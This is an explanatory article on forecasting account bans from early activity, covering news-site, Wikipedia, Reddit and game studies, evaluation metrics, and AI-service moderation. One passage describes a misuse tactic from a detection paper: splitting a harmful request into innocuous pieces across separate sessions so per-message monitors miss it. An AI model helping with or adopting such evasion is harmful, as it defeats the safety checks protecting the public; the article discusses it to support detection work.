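# Predicting Future Bans from a New Account's First Interactions, in Online Communities and AI Services

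## What does it mean to predict that an account will be banned?

Ban prediction means estimating, from what an account does soon after joining an online service, whether the people who run the service will later ban it. A ban is a lasting removal of an account's access, unlike a suspension, which is temporary. Ban prediction is a branch of content moderation, which enforces a service's rules about what users may post or do. *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2015), a study of commenters on three news sites, uses the term "future-banned users" for active users whom moderators later ban and "never-banned users" for those they never ban.

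Researchers want an early forecast because abusive accounts stay active for a long time. Cheng and colleagues found that the average future-banned user on CNN.com wrote 264 posts over 42 days before being banned. Other readers put up with these posts in the meantime, and moderators had to find and delete 124 of them by hand. A correct warning after the tenth post would have spared readers and moderators most of this.

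Companies that run AI services also ban accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. If a forum can learn something about a new member from ten comments, perhaps an AI company can learn something from a new account's first sessions, meaning its first few separate conversations or runs of API requests (requests that a customer's own software sends to the model). It is not obvious from the forum research whether it can, or what it could reasonably do with the answer. Other members of a forum read what a user writes and can reply, vote or report it, whereas a conversation with an AI model is private. Harm done with an AI service also usually happens outside the service, while the harm that gets people banned from a forum mostly happens on the forum.

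### One account, from first post to ban

Suppose someone opens an account called marlow77 in a newspaper's comment section in March and posts ten comments in the first week. The site's software records features of these comments, which are numbers that describe behaviour. Eight of the comments are replies, six are in one thread, other readers have reported three, and a moderator has deleted two. Some features describe the writing, such as the length of the posts or the share of swear words. The ten comments are the observation window, and the software uses no data from after it, because including posts from the week before a ban would make the forecast much easier but much less useful.

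The features go into a classifier, a program fitted to older accounts. Each older account has the same features, taken from the same window, and a label. The label is the recorded outcome that the classifier is built to predict, in this case "banned" or "not banned". Fitting the classifier means finding the combination of features that best separates the two groups. The classifier then applies that combination to accounts whose outcome is not yet known.

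The account marlow77 gets a score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means that it resembles future-banned users more than an account with a score of 0.50 does, but we can't read it as a 71% chance of a ban until someone has compared the scores with what happened to past accounts. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out that a model can rank every case perfectly and still give a 10% risk to patients whose real rate is 40%.

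The site's operators flag an account if its score reaches a threshold they set. At a threshold of 0.6, marlow77 is flagged, but at 0.8 it would not be. The flag means the account may be heading for trouble. It is not a finding of guilt, and people have to decide how to respond. On a forum, a moderator might read the account's next few posts. On an AI service, possible responses to suspicious activity include an error message, limited access to models and a blocked account, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers.

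The flag counts as correct if a moderator bans marlow77 before the year ends, perhaps in August after a string of insults, and as a false alarm otherwise. However, researchers count an account as never banned if it hasn't been banned by the time they stop collecting data, even though a moderator might ban it the week after. And if the flag made moderators watch marlow77 more closely, the forecast helped cause the ban that seems to confirm it.

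The label also determines what a classifier predicts. Tessa, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Trial-and-Error*, trained classifiers on the behaviour of 16,540 Reddit users, much as one would train a ban predictor, but their label was whether a user abandoned the platform after Reddit had closed many communities at once. Their predictions of departure have no bearing on who deserves a ban. A classifier trained with "banned" as the label learns to predict moderators' decisions rather than who does harm. The difference could be large on an AI service. Anthropic, for example, may also terminate an account for breaching its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, so a classifier trained on all its bans might become good at identifying people who signed up from unsupported regions.

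### Judging a post, detecting an abuser, forecasting a ban

People often run together three tasks that need different evidence.

Judging a single post or request means deciding whether it breaks the rules, and the text itself may contain all the evidence needed. Much of the older research on online abuse took this approach, and Cheng and colleagues distinguish their work from attempts to recognise a malicious Wikipedia edit or comment. AI companies judge individual requests in the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. It lists classifiers that output a probability of harm as one way to catch misuse.

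Detecting an account that is already abusive requires the account's history. A crude method is to count bad posts, and Shah and colleagues suggest something close to that when they propose restrictions on a user who often triggers safety monitors. But counting fails if no single item is bad. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting AI misuse across sessions, describes an attacker who asks for innocuous components in separate conversations, so that only the collection reveals the purpose. A single alarming message, on the other hand, may come from a harmless user, such as a novelist. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* gives this sort of ambiguity as the reason people review flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time.

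Forecasting a ban is harder, and reading the comments more closely cannot remove the difficulty, because the ban has not happened yet. An account's first ten comments may all follow the rules, and the person behind it may have no plan to break them. The evidence can only be indirect: other accounts that began similarly were often banned.

In one case, the difference between detecting a violation and forecasting harm had terrible consequences. OpenAI wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that its automated system had detected a ChatGPT account, that human reviewers had examined it, and that the company had banned it in June 2025 for violating the usage policy. The reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", so they did not refer the case to the police. Eight months later, the German broadcaster DW reported, the account's owner killed two family members at home and six people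 at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The detection worked, since the account was breaking the rules and OpenAI removed it. Anticipating the shooting would have required a forecast of what the owner would do next, far from the service. A classifier that predicted bans perfectly would have predicted this ban without estimating the likelihood of a shooting.

Researchers have studied forecasting of this kind most closely on conversations. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, compared 13 models on discussions from Change My View, a debating community on Reddit. Some of these discussions ended with a comment that a moderator removed for rudeness, and others stayed civil. A model had to estimate the chance of a bad ending again after every new comment, without access to the final one. In symbols, the score at time *t* is

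ŷ(*t*) = P(event | conversation up to *t*),

and the model raises an alert as soon as ŷ(*t*) exceeds a threshold *T*. The most accurate model was right about 71.0% of the conversations, where guessing would give 50%, and it raised an alert on 34.2% of those that stayed civil. An account's history has the same form, with posts in place of comments and a ban in place of the rude ending, although an account can go on for months and most conversations cannot.

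The formula includes an implicit decision about when to act. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, argue that estimating a risk and deciding to act on it are separate tasks, and that a fixed threshold wrongly combines them. Waiting provides more evidence, but an alert that comes too late is useless, and nobody knows in advance how much time is left. In their study, nine volunteers read conversations one comment at a time and chose after each comment whether to raise an alert or reveal the next one. By the second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as the best model, but they raised false alarms on 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the model.

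The volunteers were better than the model at holding back when a quarrel was about to cool. The estimated risk fell immediately after 61% of the model's alerts, but after only 24% of theirs. They don't seem to have demanded more evidence before acting, since they raised alerts at a lower average estimated risk than the model did, 0.61 against 0.72. The experiment was small, with 84 conversations, and holding back meant that the volunteers caught only 55.6% of the conversations that did go wrong. Still, the result is a good reason not to act automatically on a high score, and sometimes to wait for a new account's next post even after ten worrying ones.

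### How to count right and wrong flags

Suppose 100 accounts join along with marlow77, a classifier scores them all after ten posts, and the operators wait a year to learn the outcomes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Later banned | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Never banned | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that truly belong to the group being sought. Here the group is future-banned users, and the base rate is 20 in 100, or 20%. (That is generous. Moderators banned 3.3% of the users in the CNN data.)

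Recall is the share of target accounts that the classifier flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The other five are misses. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the classifier flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. In this table, "innocent" has to mean "never banned" because the operators only have records of bans.

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that truly belong to the group. Moderators later banned 15 of the 23 flagged accounts, so precision is about 65%. It is easily confused with the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent accounts that were flagged. That rate is only 10% here, or 8 of 80. Confusing the two is a serious mistake, because a moderator who relied on the list of flagged accounts would be wrong about 8 of 23, more than a third. Precision is the measure that matters when deciding what anyone may fairly do to a flagged user.

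All of these except the base rate depend on where the operators put the threshold. To evaluate the scores without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUC, or "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Baygin and colleagues also describe the AUC more simply, as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a future-banned user) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The 20 future-banned and 80 never-banned accounts make 1,600 such pairs, so if the future-banned user has the higher score in 1,408 of them, the AUC is 0.88. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1 (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*).

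Nobody can work out from an AUC of 0.88 how many flagged people are innocent, even though it sounds like a low rate of mistakes, partly because that number also depends on the threshold for flagging. Suppose the operators lower the threshold to catch more abusers, and now flag 18 of the 20 future-banned users and 24 of the 80 others. The scores and the AUC stay the same, but 24 of the 42 flagged accounts are now innocent, up from 8 of 23.

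The other reason is that AUC does not reflect the base rate. It compares one future-banned user with one never-banned user at a time, so it stays the same however many never-banned users there are. Precision does change with the base rate, sometimes by a lot. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, a classifier with an AUC of 0.934 has a precision of 94.4% when half of the cases are positive and 47.2% when one in twenty is, at the same threshold. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that AUC has the same probabilistic meaning at any base rate, and so rejects some researchers' conclusion that it is too "optimistic" when the group being sought is rare. That seems right, since the mistake is to read AUC as the share of flagged users who will be banned.

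## How well did a user's first posts predict a ban on three news sites?

Cheng and colleagues published the founding study of ban prediction in 2015. They used comments posted between March 2012 and August 2013 on CNN.com (general news), Breitbart.com (politics) and IGN.com (computer games). All three sites ran their comment sections on software from Disqus, a company that gave the researchers a complete record of activity and a list of the users whom moderators had banned. The record covers about 1.7 million users, nearly 40 million posts and more than 100 million votes. Moderators banned 3.3% of users on CNN, 2.2% on Breitbart and 1.7% on IGN.

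The classifier distinguished future-banned users from never-banned users with an average AUC of 0.82, using only each user's first ten posts. That is a good result for so little evidence, but it is easy to read too much into it because the test left out most banned users and the classifier was far better at finding one kind of banned user than another.

### Which users were in the test

Bans were a convenient label because only moderators could impose them, whereas a down-vote may only mean that a reader disagrees. Cheng and colleagues excluded users with fewer than five posts, who had shown little of how they behave, and anyone who had posted a link, to remove spammers. They also excluded people who had joined before the records began and people whom moderators had banned more than once, since a temporary ban might itself have changed how they behaved.

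This left 10,476 banned users on CNN, 660 on IGN and 736 on Breitbart. The forecast also required ten posts from each user, which reduced the total for the three sites to 10,530, about one in five of the 48,683 banned users. The result therefore applies to people who stayed for a while and joined in the discussion, not to spammers or people banned after three comments.

On CNN, the average user wrote 22 posts and the average future-banned user wrote 264, so a classifier could have done well simply by picking out people who post a lot. To prevent this, the researchers matched each remaining future-banned user with a never-banned user who had written about as many posts, at about the same number per day. Differences within the pairs should then come from something other than how much the two people posted overall.

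When the researchers instead compared future-banned users with all other users, the average AUC rose to 0.87. This comparison is closer to a real moderator's task, which covers all users, but some of the extra accuracy probably comes from differences in how much users posted.

### What the classifier used

The classifier had 35 features in four families. The 20 post features are the number of words, scores for how hard the text is to read, and the share of words in categories such as swearing or positive emotion. The six activity features include posts per day, the share of posts that are replies, and the largest number of posts in any one thread (the comments under a single article). The four community features measure other readers' votes, replies and reports. Of the five moderator features, one is the share of the user's posts that moderators have deleted so far, and the others describe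 whether that share is rising or falling.

Cheng and colleagues combined the features using a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. They divided the users into ten groups, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. The table gives the AUC for each family of features alone, and then as the researchers added the families one by one.

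| Family | Alone: CNN | Alone: IGN | Alone: Breitbart | Added to those above: CNN | Added to those above: IGN | Added to those above: Breitbart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Post | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 | – | – | – |
| Activity | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Community | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Moderator | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Moderator features were the strongest family when used alone, as one would expect when the people who delete posts also decide on bans. But adding them to the other three families raised the AUC by only 0.01 on CNN, 0.04 on IGN and 0.03 on Breitbart, apparently because readers' votes and reports already carry much of the same information as deletions. Without any moderator features, the average AUC was still 0.79, compared with 0.73 when the share of deleted posts was the only feature.

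The full classifier was right about 74% of users, and 80% of those it flagged were later banned. These averages imply that it flagged about 64% of future-banned users and 16% of never-banned ones. The researchers had made the two groups equal in size, so the 80% figure would be much lower on a real site.

### Why the text told so little

The post features were the weakest family on average across the three sites, with an AUC of 0.62. Even so, Cheng and colleagues found that future-banned users swore more, used fewer positive words and fewer conciliatory ones such as "perhaps", and wrote posts that were harder to read. Their posts also had less vocabulary in common with the posts just before them in the thread, which suggests that they were more often off topic.

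But these differences were tiny. The researchers measured them with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of how widely individuals vary. For swearing and readability, *d* could be as small as about 0.05. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A *d* of 0.05 gives an AUC of 0.51, which is hardly better than guessing. Even the gap in vocabulary, with a *d* of 0.25 on CNN, gives only 0.57. Plenty of never-banned users swear, and plenty of future-banned users don't, at least in their first ten posts.

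Other people's reactions were much more informative. On CNN, a low share of up-votes alone gave an AUC of 0.67, and the share of posts that readers had reported alone gave 0.66. Either one did better than all 20 post features combined. Readers know what the thread is about and whether a remark is a joke or a provocation, and the classifier gets some of that information from their votes and reports. Without any reactions from readers or moderators, post and activity features together gave an average AUC of 0.71.

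The text of the first posts contained more predictive information than the 20 post features captured. Those features summarise the writing but discard the words themselves. As a baseline, Cheng and colleagues also fitted a cruder "bag-of-words" classifier to the words and word pairs in the posts, ignoring their order beyond that. It reached an average AUC of 0.69, higher than the post features or the activity features alone. A current language model, which can follow an argument, might well extract more still. Cheng and colleagues named better text features as a task for future work.

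Unfortunately, the bag-of-words classifier had learned something local. When the researchers fitted it to one site and tested it on another, its average AUC fell to 0.58. The full set of features held up better:

| Fitted to | Tested on CNN | Tested on IGN | Tested on Breitbart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| IGN | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Breitbart | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The classifiers' average score on sites they were not trained on is about 0.74. The CNN classifier's score on IGN was the worst in the table, even though it was trained on about sixteen times as many users as either of the others. One possible reason is that CNN's moderators deleted about a fifth of all posts, while moderators on the other two sites deleted fewer than 3%, so a deletion on CNN is weaker evidence against a user. All three are English-language news sites with the same comment software,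 so scores could fall further on a different kind of service.

### The users it missed

Banned users on these sites fell into two groups of about equal size. Moderators deleted more than half of one group's posts, often from the start, and less than half of the other's. At first, they deleted the second group's posts about as often as those of users who were never banned. They deleted more of them only in the second half of those users' time on the site.

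The classifier's recall was 0.99 for the first group and 0.41 for the second. This is the result's most serious weakness, because a forecast would be most useful for people who look ordinary at the start, and the classifier missed 59% of them. Moderators hardly need a forecast about a user when they are already deleting most of that user's posts.

Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies. Giving the second group more weight during fitting raised its recall to 0.57, while recall for the first group fell only to 0.97. A separate classifier, fitted only to distinguish the second group from other users, reached a recall of 0.83 and an AUC of 0.79. This is an improvement, but a recall of 0.83 is hard to interpret without knowing how many innocent users the classifier also flagged.

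A user's first five posts predicted a ban nearly as well as the first ten, with an average AUC of 0.80, and accuracy seemed to level off at around ten posts. But the more posts a user went on to write, the harder it was to predict the ban from the first few. The researchers also made predictions from a user's last five posts, then moved the five-post window back towards the user's first posts. The predictions got worse as the window moved further from the ban.

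Both results make sense if some people change their behavior over time. When moderators ban someone after a dozen posts, the first ten are almost all of that user's posts, and the forecast comes close to describing the behavior the moderators are about to act on. For the average future-banned user on CNN, ten posts are less than 4% of the total. The average AUC combines these two cases, so it overstates how well first posts predict distant bans, the ones an early warning would do most to prevent.

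*Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) studied what might turn an ordinary commenter into one whom moderators ban. In an experiment, 667 people took a quiz and then commented on a news article. Among those who got an easy quiz and saw harmless comments under the article, 35% of posts were trolling, which the researchers defined broadly enough to include off-topic remarks. The share was 68% among those who got a quiz so hard that they did badly and then saw three hostile comments. The researchers also predicted which CNN posts readers would flag as abusive, with an AUC of 0.74 using the preceding posts in the discussion and 0.66 using the author's whole record of flagged posts.

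They suggest that the banned users with many deletions were trolls by disposition, while the others got caught up in heated discussions. This is plausible, and if it is right, it limits how accurate any forecast from first posts can be, because a person's first week can't reveal a quarrel that happens in the second month. The evidence is indirect, though, because the 2017 analysis of CNN left out banned users and so never tested the explanation on them.

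It is also unclear how far hostile surroundings shape behaviour outside an experiment. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In the second trial, a filter cut the number of offensive posts that people saw by 95%, but they still wrote offensive posts and comments about as often as people without the filter. Nextdoor's members use their real names and addresses, so they may be less easily provoked than anonymous commenters on a news site.

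### Did the users get worse, or did the moderators get stricter?

As future-banned users kept posting, moderators deleted a growing share of their posts, while the share for never-banned users stayed about the same. In 2015 Cheng and colleagues tested whether the posts were getting worse and whether moderators were becoming less tolerant, and found support for both explanations.

Researchers took 200 future-banned and 200 never-banned users from each site and picked one post by each person, from either the first or the last tenth of everything that person wrote. They shuffled the posts and asked paid online workers to rate how appropriate each one was, from 1 to 5. On CNN, future-banned users started with lower ratings and declined more. Their average fell from 3.0 for early posts to 2.3 for late ones, while the average for never-banned users fell from 3.5 to 3.2. The workers often disagreed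 about a post, but averages over many posts can still show a trend.

To test whether moderators became less patient with future-banned users, the researchers compared early and late posts of similar quality. They had workers rate another 6,000 posts and used the ratings to fit a second classifier, which estimates how appropriate a post is from its words alone. They then paired posts that future-banned users wrote early on with posts of nearly the same estimated quality from just before the ban. Moderators were more likely to have deleted the late post. Among never-banned users, deletion did not differ significantly between early and late posts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that communities become less tolerant of future-banned users, regardless of the quality of their posts.

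I would not put full weight on that conclusion, a careful reader might say, and there are two reasons for doubt.

The estimate of post quality is rough. It had an AUC of 0.70 for distinguishing appropriate posts from inappropriate ones, and it could not account for the discussion around a post. Cheng and colleagues noted in 2017 that moderators on CNN tended to delete entire discussions rather than single posts. Of two equally good posts, one could therefore be deleted because of the thread it was in while the other stayed up.

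A future-banned user's record also ends at the point when a moderator banned them. If bans tend to follow a bad week, the last tenth of the posts will include that week, and both the writing and the deletions will look worse there even if the user's behavior had not been gradually worsening. Comparing these users with never-banned users doesn't remove the problem, because never-banned users' records don't end in a ban.

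### Did harsh deletion make users write worse?

Cheng and colleagues also examined whether moderation itself affects how users write. Among users with at least ten posts, they compared those who had four or five of their first five posts deleted with those who had one or none deleted. They matched pairs from the two groups whose first five posts had the same estimated quality, so one user in each pair seemed to have been treated much more harshly for similar writing. The users who were treated more harshly wrote worse in their next five posts.

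The same three researchers had already found something similar with votes. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) matched pairs of users whose posts had almost identical estimated quality, but where readers had voted one post up and the other down. The users whose posts were voted down afterwards wrote worse posts, and more of them. This somewhat supports the later finding, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the data came from the same company and period, and three of the four sites were the same.

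If both people in a pair wrote equally well at the start by the classifier's measure, then a difference in early writing that the classifier could detect can't explain the later difference. But matching balances only the traits that researchers observe and others that go along with them, as Stuart (2010) explains in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups differ only randomly, even in traits that nobody measured. Here, the moderators had read the posts in context. If they deleted four out of five, they may have seen sarcasm, baiting or a grudge that counting words and word pairs wouldn't reveal, and a person with a grudge would probably have gone on to write worse even without the deletions.

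Matching users on past quality can even create a difference. Suppose one user's posts usually deserve a 2.5 and another's a 3.3, but both average 3.0 over their first five posts, so they are matched. Over the next five, each tends to drift back toward their usual level, and a gap opens even if the deletions had no effect. This is regression to the mean, and it is a risk whenever the two groups differed to begin with. Zeldow and Hatfield (2021), in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*, warn that matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and produces it in others.

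The timing of the posts used for matching is also a problem. Stuart advises against matching on anything that the treatment may already have affected. The researchers matched pairs on starting quality, which they measured across all five posts, but a user who lost their first post might have written the second in anger. Matching on the later posts could hide part of a real effect, so the errors don't all bias the result in the same direction.

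A randomised trial would settle the matter, but it would mean leaving up harmful posts or deleting harmless ones by lot. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, found a way to come close without one. Facebook scores comments for violence and incitement, and it deletes many of those that score above a threshold. A comment just above the threshold is nearly the same as one just below it, so which side it lands on is close to chance. The researchers compared what the two sets of authors did next. Because some comments above the line survive and some below it don't, they divided the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the share of comments deleted:

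effect of a deletion = (change in later behaviour at the threshold) / (change in the chance of deletion at the threshold).

The data covered 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. The result was the opposite of the harsh-deletion test's. Among people with no recent violations, a deletion led to 0.12 fewer hidden or deleted comments over the following week, a drop of about half from the average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. People whose comments were deleted also commented about a third less that week. The drop in commenting was no longer significant after three or four weeks, but the drop in rule-breaking remained. Hiding a comment without telling its author had no significant effect.

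This is much stronger evidence about cause than matched pairs can provide, and it makes it hard to believe that deletion generally makes people behave worse. Both findings could still be true. On Facebook, a typical user had one comment deleted, with a warning, and that comment probably did break the rules. The people in the 2015 comparison had nearly all their early posts deleted, and some may have felt they had nothing to lose. The studies also measured different outcomes. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted the comments that Facebook later hid or deleted, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the software missed would be counted as having improved.

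How users react to a removal may also depend on who removes the post. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. Most users had no further removals after the first. Users were more likely to keep posting within the rules after a removal by a bot than after one by a named moderator or an account shared by the moderating team. They were most likely to post less after a removal by the shared account. Removals were not randomly assigned to bots, which may handle the more trivial violations, so this comparison has the same weakness as the matched pairs of 2015.

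## Do early signals predict bans on other kinds of platform?

The 2015 study covered only news sites, so its result may be specific to arguments under news articles. Other researchers have tried similar predictions on an encyclopedia, a discussion site, a video game and two social networks. The signals had some predictive value on all of them, but several of these studies tested an easier task than predicting a ban months ahead.

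### Wikipedia vandals

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteer administrators block people who damage it on purpose. Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian (2015), in *VEWS*, tried to spot these vandals before any person or program had reported them. They collected all 17,027 users who registered and were blocked for vandalism between January 2013 and July 2014. For comparison, they randomly sampled 16,549 users who registered in the same period and were not on the block list, so vandals made up 51% of the data.

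Their system, the Vandal Early Warning System (VEWS), compares each edit with the user's previous one and ignores the text. It records whether the two edits are on the same page, how many minutes passed between them, and how many links separate the two pages. It also records whether the page is an article or a "meta-page", such as a talk page where editors discuss changes. The researchers left out reverts, which are edits that somebody has undone, because a revert means somebody has already noticed a problem.

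They turned these records into features in two ways. One was a list of 11 patterns that were much more common in one group than in the other. For example, 53% of benign users re-edited the same meta-page within three minutes at some point, but only 10% of vandals did. The other treats a user's history as a walk among 60 types of edit. For each user it calculates how often type *i* led to type *j*:

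*T*(*i*, *j*) = *N*(*i*, *j*) / Σₖ *N*(*i*, *k*),

where *N*(*i*, *j*) is the number of times the user went from *i* to *j*. This gives 3,600 numbers per user, most of them zero, which a neural network compresses. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, then makes the decision. The patterns alone gave an accuracy of 86.6%, the walks 87.4%, and both together 87.8%. The combined system identified 15,203 of the vandals, a recall of 89%, and wrongly flagged about 13% of benign users.

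Most of that accuracy was available after a single edit. About 65% of benign users made their first edit on a meta-page, compared with 10% of vandals, so a rule that flags anyone who starts on an article classifies 77.4% of users correctly. Accuracy rose quickly over the first ten edits and then levelled off. VEWS identified a vandal after 2.13 edits on average, while ClueBot NG, a program that scores individual edits and undoes the worst, needed 3.78. Adding information about reverts improved accuracy by only about two percentage points.

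The one-edit rule also flags 35% of benign users, just because they start by editing an article, so it is a weaker early warning than it looks. The average of 2.13 edits is similarly misleading because it covers only the vandals. If a system checks after every edit and acts on the first bad score, each check is another chance to flag an innocent user by mistake.

Vandals also had much shorter histories than benign users, averaging 9.4 edits against 36.8. Accuracy may level off at ten edits partly because a typical vandal makes no more than that. Longer histories also gave benign users more chances to show a pattern that identified them, such as the quick meta-page edit. The researchers deliberately left out the number of edits, but features like this one can still indirectly reflect it. Cheng and colleagues dealt with the same problem on the news sites by matching users on how much they posted.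 The one-edit result is the most convincing of these figures because a difference in history length can't affect it.

Even so, VEWS is closer to detecting an abuser than to forecasting a ban. Many vandals presumably start with vandalism, so their first edit may already be the offence. Such accounts are much easier to identify early than the news commenters who looked ordinary for months.

### A new forecast after every post

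In *Predicting Dynamic Embedding Trajectory in Temporal Interaction Networks* (2019), Kumar, Zhang and Leskovec built a model called JODIE that updates its estimate of a user after each action. They tested it on a month of Reddit posts and a month of Wikipedia edits. The Reddit data covered the 10,000 most active users in the 1,000 most active communities. The Wikipedia data covered 8,227 editors who had each made at least five edits to the 1,000 most-edited pages.

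JODIE keeps an embedding for each user, a list of 128 numbers that summarises the user's behaviour so far. It keeps another for each subreddit or page. When someone posts in a subreddit, the model works through these steps:

1. It takes the user's embedding from just before the post, *u*(*t*⁻), and the subreddit's, *i*(*t*⁻). It also takes a list *f* describing the words in the post, and the time Δ since the user's previous post.
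2. It combines them into a new embedding for the user: *u*(*t*) = σ(*W*₁*u*(*t*⁻) + *W*₂*i*(*t*⁻) + *W*₃*f* + *W*₄Δ). The *W*s are weights that the model learns in training, and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. It updates the subreddit's embedding in the same way, using the user's old one. A subreddit's embedding thus comes to reflect the people who post there, and it influences the embedding of the next person who does.
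4. While the user is away, it lets the embedding drift: *û*(*t* + Δ) = (1 + *w*) × *u*(*t*), where *w* is a list of numbers that grow in proportion to the time elapsed. After a minute the estimate has hardly moved, and after a week it may have moved a lot.
5. From the drifted embedding it predicts where the user will post next. Training adjusts the weights to make this prediction more accurate.

The model's second task is to predict bans. After each post, another part of the model uses the user's embedding to output a ban score. The correct score is 1 for a banned user's last post before the ban and 0 for every other post in the data. Kumar and colleagues trained the model on both tasks at once, because there are so few bans that a model trained only to predict them would tend to memorise them.

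Bans followed 366 of the 672,447 Reddit posts (0.05%) and 217 of the 157,474 Wikipedia edits (0.14%). These rates are so low because the model classifies posts rather than users, and each banned user has only one last post. About 3.7% of the Reddit users and 2.6% of the Wikipedia editors were banned, which is close to the share on the news sites. A model that caught every ban on Wikipedia and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other edits would still raise about 36 false alarms for each ban.

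The researchers trained JODIE on the first 60% of interactions, used the next 20% to choose the best version, and tested it on the last 20%. Its AUC was 0.831 on Wikipedia and 0.599 on Reddit, compared with 0.804 and 0.586 for the best of the five other models. If bans were spread evenly over the month, the test data contained only about 43 bans on Wikipedia and 73 on Reddit, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

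An AUC of 0.599 is poor, but it doesn't show that Reddit bans are unpredictable. Under this labelling, a banned user's second-to-last post counts as a negative example. A model that flagged the user ten posts before the ban would therefore be penalised, so the score depends as much on predicting when a ban will happen as on identifying who will be banned. The users were also Reddit's most active, not newcomers. JODIE was not given data on votes, reports or deleted posts, which were the best signals on the news sites, and this may have hurt its predictions.

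### Punishing players who have already been reported

*League of Legends* is an online game in which two teams, usually of five, fight each other. From 2011 its maker, Riot Games, ran a "Tribunal" in which players voted on whether to punish players reported by others for abuse or sabotage. For *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, Blackburn and Kwak (2014) collected 1.46 million of these cases from North America, Western Europe and South Korea. They trained a random forest, the same kind of classifier as in the news-site study, to predict whether the verdict would be "punish" or "pardon".

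This is not early prediction. A player reached the Tribunal only after hundreds of reports over dozens of matches, and each case showed the jurors up to five of those matches. Blackburn and Kwak also don't state what share of cases ended in punishment. The study is useful mainly because it compares three kinds of evidence about the same people:

- how the player and others performed in the match (364 features), with an AUC of 0.719
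- how many reports the player received and for what (28 features), with an AUC of 0.720
- what people wrote in the chat (60 features), with an AUC of 0.716

All the features together gave 0.799, so each kind of evidence must contain something that the others lack.

Other players' reports did no better than the scoreboard, although readers' reactions worked well on the news sites. Everyone in these data already had a great many reports, and the accused had been selected mostly on that basis. The reports could then help only with the harder task of telling bad cases from worse ones.

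The chat features were crude. The main one was the average "happiness" of a player's words, based on volunteers' ratings of 1,034 English words on a scale from 1 to 9. Punished players averaged 5.725 and pardoned players 5.779. Despite this tiny gap, it was the most informative feature in the full model.

The labels were also noisy. The classifier was trained on Tribunal verdicts, and Riot said its own staff agreed with those about 80% of the time. It worked best when Blackburn and Kwak trained it only on cases where the jurors agreed overwhelmingly. It was also better at recognising clear pardons (AUC 0.88) than clear punishments (0.75). Blackburn and Kwak suggest letting software handle the obvious cases and leaving the doubtful ones to people. They consider a wrongful punishment worse than a wrongful pardon, because an innocent player who is punished may quit the game, while a guilty player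 who is pardoned will probably come before the Tribunal again.

*Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) describes the same data as reports on "1.46 million toxic players", although the Tribunal pardoned some of them. Any list of flagged people is easy to mislabel in this way.

A more recent game study looked at new accounts, but not at bans. *Drafting for the Players* (2026) tried to identify experienced players using new accounts in a team battle game. Among 13,048 new accounts with at least 20 games, a statistical model flagged 1,327 whose early results were suspiciously good. A classifier applied at the 20th game then predicted which accounts would stay unusually successful, with an AUC of 0.74. Its best signal was the style of play visible in the scoreboard. Twenty games evidently provide some information about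 who is using an account, but not about whether that person means harm.

### Catching fake accounts with little or no content

Social networks also remove accounts that have posted almost nothing. *Friend or Faux* (2020) reports that Facebook disabled over 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, most of them during registration or within minutes of it. Accounts that new have no conversations to read, so detection has to rely on other evidence.

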